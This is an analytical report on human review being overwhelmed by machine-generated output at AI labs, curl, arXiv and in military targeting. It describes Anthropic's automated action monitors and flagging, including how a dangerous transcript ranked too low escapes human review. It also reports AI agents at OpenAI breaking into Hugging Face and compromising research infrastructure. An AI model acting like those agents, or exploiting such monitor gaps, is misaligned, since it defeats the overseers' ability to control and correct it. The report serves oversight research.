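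Other figures are opinions. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the company's newest model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic's view that Claude's code had caught up with human code by mid-2026 is also based on what many of its staff believe, though not all staff agree.

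Anthropic gave no numbers to support its statement about the bottleneck, such as how long changes wait for review, how many a person reads or how these figures have changed. The line counts make the claim plausible, but other evidence suggests that review is not limiting the company's progress much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Review may slow some work without limiting the overall pace, or Anthropic may be finding ways round it.

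Some staff say they read less code themselves. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had little choice but to ask one copy of a model to read another's output, and that people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in July 2026 that Anthropic was at a stage where people manage by exception, with automatic reviews among the safeguards. Statements from three people can't show how common the practice is.

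### Public code from 224 organisations

Outsiders can't inspect how these companies review their private code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects on GitHub from 224 organisations. They compared the first three months of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026, following 337 regular contributors throughout. The median contributor's output rose 183%, from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. The increase was 202% among contributors with detectable AI use, but even those with no detectable use more than doubled their output.

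Some of that second group were probably using AI too. The researchers could identify AI-written code only from traces such as the labels some coding tools add, and they found such traces in about 17% of pull requests by mid-2026. They treat this figure as a minimum because some tools leave no trace and developers can remove the labels.

The table leaves out a small number of very high-volume accounts. The last two rows are simple divisions of the study's monthly totals.

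| | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that a person reviewed | 77–78% | 79% | 71% |
| The same, giving projects with more core contributors more weight | 70–74% | 78% | 78% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Comment rate compared with early 2024 | 100% | 46% | 36% |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
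| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The large fall in comments per thousand lines, which was similar in the 332 projects active throughout, mostly reflects longer pull requests. Comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, while the pull requests grew by 65% or more. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which nobody would read closely. As at the company that doubled its output, AI review tools may already be making some of the comments that people used to make.

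Longer changes should get more comments if reviewers examine every line as carefully as before, so reviews have probably become less thorough. The comment rate fell almost as much for code without an AI label, either because much of that code was also AI-written or because busy reviewers were spending less time on everything.

The evidence on how many pull requests people reviewed is more reassuring. Throughout the study, people reviewed close to 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The share was usually about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written ones, but that comparison counts every pull request equally, so a few projects that merge a lot of AI code with little review can widen the gap. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more core contributors, so in a typical well-staffed project, people were as likely to review an AI-written change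 as any other.

The pattern was very different for the 42 high-volume accounts, which had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, whether or not they showed signs of AI. Their share of all merged pull requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%, while the proportion of their merged pull requests that a person reviewed fell from about half to 20%. In projects that were active throughout, that proportion fell only to about 44%.

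Across all groups, coverage fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without the high-volume accounts, it barely changed. People have therefore continued to review ordinary contributors' work but have not kept up with the accounts that submit the most. Whether this is dangerous depends on what those accounts submit, which the study did not classify. It is sensible to skip review of a routine update to a list of software versions, but less so for a new feature that an agent wrote.

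These results are only a rough guide to Anthropic and OpenAI. They report that AI writes around 80% of their new code, far above the 17% that the study could trace to AI, so their reviewers could be under much more pressure. But they can pay reviewers, while many open-source projects rely on volunteers.

### Finding defects

The case for automated review is strongest for finding ordinary bugs. Software can check every line of every change, and fatigue or a heavy workload doesn't make it less thorough. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Engineers whom the company considers among the best in the world at building such systems had missed those bugs.

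This test shows that the software catches errors people miss, but not that it could replace human reviewers. It covered only bugs that had already got past reviewers, so it can't show how many of the bugs they caught would have been missed by the software.

For example, suppose human reviewers catch 80 of every 100 bugs, and the software would catch seven of the 20 they miss. If the software would also catch 70 of the 80 that reviewers catch, replacing the reviewers with it would let 23 bugs through instead of 20. If it would catch 78 of the 80, only 15 would get through. Using both would let 13 through in either case. Anthropic could find out which situation it is in by running the software on old changes in which a person found the bug. It would also need to count false alarms.

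Automated review is probably the better way to find most defects at the volumes of code these companies now produce. The realistic alternative is an expert with a few minutes to check several hundred lines, and automated review should usually find more defects than someone that rushed. However, the same family of models writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer may miss the same kinds of mistakes that the writer makes.

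### Understanding the code

Review also teaches people what their colleagues have built. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the change. If software reviews the code instead, it may find every bug without anyone at the company learning how the new code works.

Taking problems to AI may reduce contact between colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them, because researchers now take such problems to an agent. This saves time, but the sessions also helped staff learn what other teams were doing. Claude is also faster than colleagues at small favours, such as getting a script to run, but an Anthropic employee called each one "a lost bid for human collaboration".

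Experimental evidence also supports this. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI were then worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they didn't finish much faster. The participants were learning something new, so the effect on experienced engineers may be smaller.

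An engineer who doesn't know how some code works can also ask an AI to explain it, which is often faster than finding the colleague who wrote it. The explanation may be enough for a routine repair, but it is less useful when the engineer has to decide whether to trust the AI that gave it. This approach also depends on the AI being able to solve the problem, and another Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

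### The power to refuse

A human reviewer can stop a change for reasons other than bugs, such as thinking an experiment is too risky to run. Automated systems can also stop actions. One at Anthropic checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system looks for problems afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further checking, and IT之家 reports that about 50 with the highest priority go to a person.

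People could not read everything the second system flags. At ten minutes each, 100,000 transcripts would take more than 400 full-time staff, while 50 take one person about a day. But if people read only those 50, they can object only to what the software selects. If it ranks a dangerous transcript too low, no one with the authority to intervene will see it. People could read a random sample of the other 99,950 to find out how often that happens.

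OpenAI says that people still make the larger decisions about whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. The pause was more consequential than rejecting a pull request, but it came after the damage, whereas code review is meant to prevent problems.

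### Has thinner review caused an incident?

Nobody has publicly traced an incident at an AI developer to reduced human review of code. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that isolates training programs from other systems, restored it with more restrictions, and extended its monitoring. Those responses suggest that OpenAI had failed to contain the agents rather than that a reviewer had too little time. The claude.ai bugs are more relevant because engineers missed them, but Anthropic hasn't said whether the changes that introduced them received less attention than they would have a few years earlier.

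The absence of a known case is only mildly reassuring. To trace an incident to hurried review, investigators would need to know who reviewed the faulty change and for how long, and have some reason to think a slower reading would have caught the error. Companies seldom publish such records. A proposal by Chan and colleagues, described by Bodkin and colleagues, would fill this gap by having developers go back over their defects and record how serious each one was, how long it took to find, and how much human and automated review the change had received.

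### Waiting before a stronger model helps build the next

Proposals to slow AI development could also relieve reviewers. In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal requirement to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

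Waiting some months to deploy a new model would give a company time to test it before trusting it with important code, and would postpone the next jump in the amount of code to review. It would do little for reviewers who are already overloaded, because the existing models would keep writing code in the meantime and a review queue that was already growing would keep growing.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra, then its newest model, to more secure systems because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power in use for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved work to other models, where computing power for the same kind of training rose by 17%. This made up about 85% of the loss, so the total hardly fell.

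That is a fair result if the danger comes from one powerful model, but moving work to a slightly weaker model does little to help if people can't keep up with the volume. A company that waited alone would also lose ground to its competitors, which is why Amodei wants a law. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

### Evaluators inside the companies

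Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. METR's assessment gives an idea of what such evaluators can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews, and that Anthropic did not pay for it.

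Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report showed METR how close the estimated speedup in AI research was to a factor of two, which readers of the public version alone could not have known. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version expressed this with less certainty, giving a central estimate of just under two and describing a higher figure as plausible. After reading it, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

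The public still had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

A team of this size can test a company's argument about risk, but it can't take over reviewing the code that the company's engineers no longer read. With access to the code history, evaluators could find out how much review still happens. They could publish review coverage for the code that trains, tests and monitors models, and reread a random sample of approved changes. Neither company has committed to letting evaluators test whether its staff understand the code.

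### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose such a test, called a comprehension audit. Independent experts choose a piece of research, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, and study it without telling the staff responsible. They then call the staff at short notice to a meeting of up to 90 minutes. The staff have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display things, but not to answer questions.

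Each important aspect needs only one person who can explain it, and nobody has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team shows that it has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

A fictional example in the paper shows what an audit might find. A team has built a system that tries out many versions of a model and automatically promotes the one with the best score. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and a person reviewed every pull request. The team leader explains the design well and says that the system leaves out any run that stops early. A colleague checks the code and finds that it gives missing results an average score, so an unfinished run could beat a finished one. No one in the room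 knows whether this has already happened, and the team fails the audit despite its 100% review coverage.

The audits check a random sample of a company's work. If a proportion f of the work would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Seventeen audits in three months is a small number for a large company.

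If nobody understands a quarter of a company's work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one case, but a company in that state is already in serious trouble. At a rate of 5%, 17 audits would have only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. These figures also assume that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they overlooked half, the 99% would fall to 90%. Finding one failure in 17 audits would also leave the true rate very uncertain, since it could be below 1% or above 25%. The researchers therefore want auditors to choose some work because it looks risky, for instance when a team's output has tripled while its review comments have become fewer.

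The prospect of an audit may matter more than its findings. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Engineers who might have to explain their work in an audit have a reason to read it beforehand. Reading takes time, so a company that expected its engineers to pass the audit would have to accept less output from them or give them fewer agents to supervise.

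An audit tests whether people understand the work, not whether the work is right. In another of the paper's examples, an engineer draws a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, but passes because they understand the work and can discuss the weakness. So audits would complement automated review, with software looking for defects and auditors checking that people still know what the software is reviewing.

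The auditors' independence is the weakest part of the plan. A failed audit could delay a valuable release, and an auditor who relies on the company for access or income would have reason to be lenient, much like the property inspectors at Perrow's reinsurance company. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection would be a law that prevents the company from choosing its own auditor.

No AI developer has tried the method. The researchers suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, with two auditors working full-time for about three months. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. The pilot would test whether auditors agree with each other and how much time the meetings take. It could not show whether a company would accept a delay, because a failure during the pilot would not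 stop a release.

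## curl and arXiv: limiting what outsiders send in

The free software project curl takes security reports from anyone, and arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals have reviewed them, takes submissions from researchers all over the world. Both have only a small group to check what comes in. Like other organisations that accept work from the public, they don't employ the people who send it, so they can't tell them to slow down, reward them for something other than output, or move some of them to reviewing, as a company could with its engineers when its reviewers can't keep up.

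Outsiders also have less reason than employees to be careful. A product manager who gives an engineer half-working code has to keep working with that engineer, but someone who reports a security hole that doesn't exist to curl loses almost nothing when the project rejects the report, and can send similar ones to other projects the same day. Any number of outsiders can submit material, whereas a firm decides how many people it employs and which tools they use.

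### False alarms at curl

curl transfers data over the internet, and many other software makers build it into their products. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws, on a platform run by the company HackerOne. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, reviews the results in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The scheme paid out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each.

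Reports began to get worse in the second half of 2024 and deteriorated quickly in 2025. In earlier years more than 15% described real vulnerabilities, but from the start of 2025 fewer than 5% did. Stenberg blames a surge of AI-written reports about flaws that don't exist, and suspects that AI also misled many people who sent in more credible-looking reports. Earlier researchers had probably found the easiest bugs, which may explain part of the fall but wouldn't explain the sharp rise in the number of reports over the same year.

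Some false reports took a long time to disprove. A convincing one names a piece of code and describes an attack on it, so someone has to work through the code to show that the attack would fail. Suppose three people spend an hour each on every report. When 15% of reports are real, the team spends 20 person-hours reviewing reports for every vulnerability it confirms. At 5%, it spends 60, before anyone starts on a fix. Stenberg also describes a serious mental toll on the people doing this work.

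curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems'". With an average reward of $1,150 and a one-in-twenty chance of success, a report would be worth about $57 to its sender, who might need only a few minutes to produce it with AI.

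Money can't be the whole explanation, because HackerOne's figures showed that other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had received about the same number of reports as before or slightly fewer. Stenberg suspects the reward was a large part of the problem but says the exact reason curl suffered more than others is still unknown.

The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. By late February Stenberg had decided this was a mistake, and *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne, without the bounty. Because the project dropped the bounty and switched platforms at the same time, then switched back, it would be hard to tell from the number of reports how much effect dropping the bounty had.

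AI has also helped people find real bugs in curl. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a Swedish news story quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. A ban on AI would therefore have kept out useful reports. The trouble came from people who submitted AI output without checking it, and a reader can't always identify unchecked reports from the writing.

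AI-written code had not caused curl the same trouble. When someone proposes a change, about 200 automated jobs test it, and nobody on the project needs to look at it until it passes. A security report usually describes a flaw in prose, which software can't test in the same way. The project could require every reporter to supply a program that triggers the flaw, but this would exclude people who notice a real flaw before they can show how to exploit it.

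### From finding flaws to fixing them

A project's team can close a false report once it has disproved it, but a real flaw needs a fix, a test, a new release and a public warning. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use a powerful AI model to search important software for security flaws, has found more than ten thousand serious ones. The bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to patching them. If each fix took one working day, ten thousand fixes would take one person about 45 years. The work is also hard to share, because often only a few people know a given piece of code well enough to repair it safely.

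Anthropic also offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation, as Stenberg noted in a May 2026 comment quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. This access lets maintainers search their own code when they have time to act on the results, instead of waiting for strangers to report problems. It reduces the pressure on them only if the model also helps them write and test the fixes.

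A fix protects nobody until people install it. A project such as curl publishes a new version, companies that use curl in their products test it and prepare updates, and customers install those updates. The last step can be slow. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows, and nearly two months later the WannaCry attack spread through computers that still lacked it, disrupting hospitals in Britain. The credit agency Equifax failed to install a different patch released the same month, and intruders used the unpatched flaw to steal the personal data of about 147 million people. These cases show that customers can suffer even when a software maker fixes a flaw in time, but they are famous disasters and so a poor guide to the usual delay, and both happened long before AI could find flaws in bulk.

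Each group in this chain can ease its own workload at another's expense, much as the shifts did on the conventional coal face:

- Researchers who find a flaw often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish it whether or not a fix exists. This puts pressure on the maintainers.
- Maintainers who release fixes as soon as they are ready give the companies that use their software more versions to test.
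- A company that saves up fixes for a quarterly update spares its customers some disruption but leaves them exposed for longer. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the public code to work out where the hole was.
- Customers who can't upgrade ask for repairs to old versions, which sends work back to the companies and maintainers.

The last human check is an administrator who tests updates before installing them. With 50 updates a week instead of ten, the administrator can either delay updates or install some untested. When an update fixes a serious flaw, installing it untested is often safer than waiting, but then nobody at the organisation has checked whether the update is faulty or malicious.

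### How arXiv checks papers

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. They look at each paper before it appears, check that the author has put it in the right category, and decide whether it is a proper piece of research that would interest people in the field. They can move a paper to another category or decline it. This is a much lighter check than a journal's peer review, and authors don't receive comments on their work.

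Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then roughly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Staff and moderators also had to deal with almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, more than one for every five papers. 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, notes that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026, while those to other categories roughly doubled.

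Much of this may be good research that AI helped people finish sooner. arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it and the paper meets its standards. But moderators were also seeing more thin papers, more studies split into several publications, and more dense AI-written text. Raphael Wimmer, a human-computer interaction researcher, showed how little effort a paper can now take by using an AI tool to write one in 54 seconds about an experiment that had never happened.

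arXiv had already tightened its rules several times. Gault (2026) describes how its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers in late 2025, although *Flow-by-Flow* notes that papers which had already passed peer review were exempt. In January 2026 arXiv began to require first-time authors to find an established author who would endorse them. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit unchecked AI output. To impose a ban, moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", as CERN Courier (2026) reports, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers.

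### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, on top of its existing limit of three active submissions at a time. Boboris explains that people could once write papers only so fast, and moderators restrained the few who went far beyond the usual rate. With AI, nobody knows what a reasonable rate is. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it works this out and improves its moderation tools.

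Fairness was another reason. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

A rejected paper still counts towards the submitter's limit of two papers a month, because a moderator has had to read it. Submitters can withdraw a paper before arXiv announces it without it counting. The limit covers all categories together but applies only to the person who submits the paper, so a team of five could submit ten papers a month by taking turns. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this.

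A stricter rule would count each paper towards every author's limit, as some conferences do, but this can hurt people whose co-authors submit too many papers. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (Cao, 2025) examined how AI conferences enforce their limits and proposed a method that was fairer in case studies than existing ones, including the one the computer vision conference CVPR used in 2025. arXiv's rule avoids punishing co-authors but is much easier to get round.

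### The first month under the cap

In October arXiv received a record 42,152 papers, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by an average of just under 3% a month, so there was no visible slowdown.

This makes it unlikely that the cap removed a large share of all papers. Either most papers came from people who already submitted only one or two a month, or teams shared out the submitting. A single month can't show much more, because submissions rise and fall with the academic year and conference deadlines. If October is usually far busier than September, a rise of 4.4% could mean that the cap reduced submissions. A better test would compare the change from September to October with the same change in earlier years, and track submissions for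 several months.

The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of whether the cap helped the moderators. Suppose moderators spend three minutes on each of 38,000 ordinary papers and half an hour on each of 2,000 troublesome ones, or 2,900 hours in all. If the cap kept out half of the troublesome papers, submissions would fall by only 2.5%, which a month of normal growth would hide, but the moderators would save 500 hours, or 17% of their work. For outsiders to tell whether this happened, arXiv would need to publish waiting times, support tickets and the share of papers that moderators decline.

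### The argument for limiting the inflow

*Flow-by-Flow* gives the general case for such limits. Reviewers can't keep up once utilisation passes 1, meaning that work arrives faster than they can review it. This overload becomes permanent when people must remain accountable for the decisions, the supply of reviewers grows slowly, and anyone can submit. The paper argues that reviewers then either leave items unread or read each one less carefully, and approval becomes nominal.

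Hiring can't solve this for long if the work grows by a steady percentage each year while the number of reviewers grows by a fixed amount. If the reviewing workload grows at a rate g a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by log 2/log(1 + g) years. arXiv's submissions grew by nearly 10% a year from 2016 to 2024, and at that rate doubling the moderators would have delayed the overload by about seven and a half years. At the recent rate of 40%, the delay would be two years. Slowing the growth helps much more, because it gives the institution longer to adapt each time it adds capacity.

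The mathematics is simple and correct, but it assumes that growth continues and that review capacity can't keep pace. Automated checks might let capacity grow as quickly as the workload. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that an accountable person would still have to verify the checks, though for a light check such as arXiv's, auditing a sample could be enough.

There is some evidence that overloaded reviewers let errors through. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by two large conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. It also cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference. Neither figure proves that overload was the cause. Referees may never have checked references closely, and some would use AI to write reviews even with plenty of time.

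curl and arXiv took a different course from the one the argument predicts. Their reviewers became slower and more tired, but there is no sign that they began approving everything before the organisations restricted what came in. Both were in a good position to resist, since no sales team was demanding quick decisions and neither lost revenue by refusing work. For an organisation that earns money from every approval, nominal review is a more likely result. *Flow-by-Flow* in fact places arXiv outside the fields that concern it most, such as patents and court filings, where a mistaken approval can do severe harm.

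### Why a cap may not be enough

A cap on how many papers an author can submit doesn't limit the work of checking each one. Authors who can submit only two have a reason to make them longer and denser, and AI makes that easy. The total number of submissions to arXiv could also keep growing if AI allows many more people to write papers, or if existing authors persuade colleagues to submit for them.

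*Flow-by-Flow* therefore proposes combining three measures. Each verified person could make a limited number of ordinary submissions, a score based on features such as length and references would identify unusually demanding ones, and reviewers would work only a fixed number of hours. People could still make demanding or additional submissions by giving up some of their own time, for example by waiting in an office for several hours. The paper uses this example only to show that a suitable method exists and does not recommend it.

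In 100,000 simulations, each with different assumptions, the paper compared this plan with only adding reviewers. The full plan delayed overload by a median of three extra years. A limit on submissions without the score did better than adding reviewers in only 16% of simulations and worse in 55%. The model assumes that submissions get harder to review every year and that running the scheme takes resources away from hiring. When submissions didn't get harder, the limit prevented overload for the full 30 years, but this follows almost directly from the starting assumptions that reviewers have at least half their time free and that the limit lets submissions no more than double. arXiv's moderators had no such spare time in September. Nobody has tested the full plan in practice.

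### Good work that a limit keeps out

Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, thinks arXiv chose the wrong remedy. If a small share of authors causes the trouble, the rules should target them. A dishonest group can get around the cap by rotating its submitters, but the cap still restricts a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work or a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. Because rejected papers count, an author with an unusual idea may not risk one of two allowed submissions on it. Avasthi also objects to treating short papers as a problem, since a negative result or a single useful dataset can help another laboratory long before a full article appears.

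For most honest authors the cap means a delay of weeks, but the endorsement rule can keep someone out altogether. A first-time author used to need only an email address from a reputable institution and now needs an established author in the same field to vouch for them (Library Learning Space, 2026). Finding an endorser is easy for a doctoral student with a well-known supervisor and much harder for someone at a small university with no contacts in the field.

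An organisation can also make careless submissions less attractive. *Flow-by-Flow* uses a simple model in which people submit something if the likely benefit outweighs the effort and expense of preparing and sending it. AI has made preparation easier, but an organisation can lower the benefit by removing a reward, or make sending more expensive by charging a fee.

| Measure | What it changes | Good work it may lose | How people can get round it |
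|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, as at arXiv | How much each person can send | Papers from productive laboratories | Co-authors take turns |
| Fee | The cost of sending | Reports from people who can't easily pay | Wealthier senders pay |
| Removed reward, as at curl | The benefit of sending | Bugs found by people who need the income | People who want recognition carry on |
| Automated screening, as for curl's code | How much reaches a person | Unusual work that software misjudges | Senders use AI to revise until it passes |

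Removing a reward is the simplest of these measures to run, but it only works if the organisation controls the reward. arXiv doesn't pay authors. They submit because papers help them get noticed, hired and funded, and arXiv can't change that. The danger for curl is that, without payment, skilled researchers will look for flaws in other software instead, though Stenberg expects the best reporters to keep coming.

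He also rejected a fee, partly because taking payments from many countries, handling refunds and answering complaints would create more work. A fee would also put off some people who had found real problems. A refundable deposit would be fairer to them, but it would need the same administration, and someone would still have to judge each report before returning the money. Fees can also change what people send without making it easier to review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on the European Patent Office, where applicants made fewer separate claims after claim fees rose in 2008 but kept the same breadth of protection.

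Automated screening can save the most time where a machine can test the work, as with curl's code. Avasthi wants arXiv to use it for papers too. Software could check whether an author's statistics match the deposited data, and papers with a clear trail of data and code could go through quickly. This would suit a computational study better than a philosophical argument or a mathematical proof written in ordinary prose. Such screening also needs tools that arXiv is still developing. Authors would also learn what the software looks for.

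It would be safest to start with faults that software can find and a person can quickly confirm, such as references that don't exist. arXiv already treats these as grounds for a ban. Software that judged whether a paper was interesting would make more debatable mistakes, and if it rejected papers without involving a moderator, their authors would lose the human review that the cap is meant to protect.

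## Military targeting: approval of machine-produced targets

curl and arXiv could restrict what came in partly because nobody was pressing their reviewers to approve it. In a war, the commanders who approve targets are often the people who want more of them. Nobody can reverse an approval after the strike, and the person it concerns has no way to object beforehand.

### From intelligence to strike

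Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces or IDF (2024), describes its targeting procedure in a published account that it last updated in October 2026. An analyst studies intelligence such as satellite images, intercepted calls and informants' reports, and proposes a building or a person as a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the proposal. Other specialists add operational, legal and humanitarian advice, and a commander decides whether to strike. For each strike, staff must also take feasible precautions and estimate the harm to civilians. International law forbids a strike if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality.

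*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a similar sequence in the US Army. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, keep only the lawful ones, rank them, assign them to firing units and fire.

Software has sped up the search for candidate targets more than any other step, because it can go through far more data than analysts could read. It also does clerical work between the steps, such as passing a request to the next officer or matching a target with an available aircraft. Under both countries' rules, people still judge whether a candidate is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian deaths are acceptable, so faster searching gives them more work.

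### What Israeli officials have said on record

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the army had set up a targets unit in 2019, with hundreds of officers and soldiers using AI. He said the unit's system produced 100 new targets a day during the 11-day Gaza war of May 2021, while in the past the army had at times produced 50 a year in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, quotes the interview and describes a system called Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", which recommends buildings to attack. The IDF confirms that it first used Habsora in an operation in 2021.

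Kochavi's comparison exaggerates the change. The army attacked thousands of targets in Gaza in 2008 and again in 2014, which it could not have done with only 50 new targets a year, so that figure probably describes quiet periods. The number of targets attacked in each war gives a fairer comparison. The daily rates here are the totals that +972 Magazine compiled, divided by the number of days they cover.

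| War in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The army already had the new system in 2021, yet it attacked fewer targets a day that year than in 2012. The rate tripled only in 2023, after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October killed around 1,200 people in Israel. Faster target production therefore did not raise the rate of attack by itself, but it may have removed a limit set by the supply of targets. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 a senior military official told the Jerusalem Post that the army could, for the first time, produce targets faster than it attacked them.

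Officials also spoke openly about a change in policy. On 9 October 2023 the IDF's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said, "The emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, told reporters that the force no longer fired small warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". According to the IDF, half of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a category that includes public buildings and tower blocks, which are easy to find without AI.

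### What intelligence officers told +972 Magazine

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They described a second system, Lavender, which rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learns from data on known members and looks for people with similar traits, such as the same patterns of phone contact. Four of the officers said it had marked about 37,000 people. Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person got home.

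According to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers act on a selection without looking at the intelligence behind it. For supposed junior members, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. One senior officer, whom the article calls B., reviewed dozens of targets a day, spent about 20 seconds on each, and claimed to have "zero added value as a human".

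At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Half an hour each would take 18,500 hours.

This check could not catch the most common mistake. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, all of whom would pass it. If the account is right, approval was almost purely nominal. An officer authorised every target, so review coverage was complete, but the review had almost no depth.

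The real error rate may have been higher than 10%. That figure came from one sample, and a sample drawn at one threshold is a poor guide to errors at a lower one. B. said the army changed Lavender's threshold according to how many targets it needed. On days when too few people qualified, the army attacked people with lower ratings. When it defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. Even at 10%, Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list, though not all of them were necessarily attacked.

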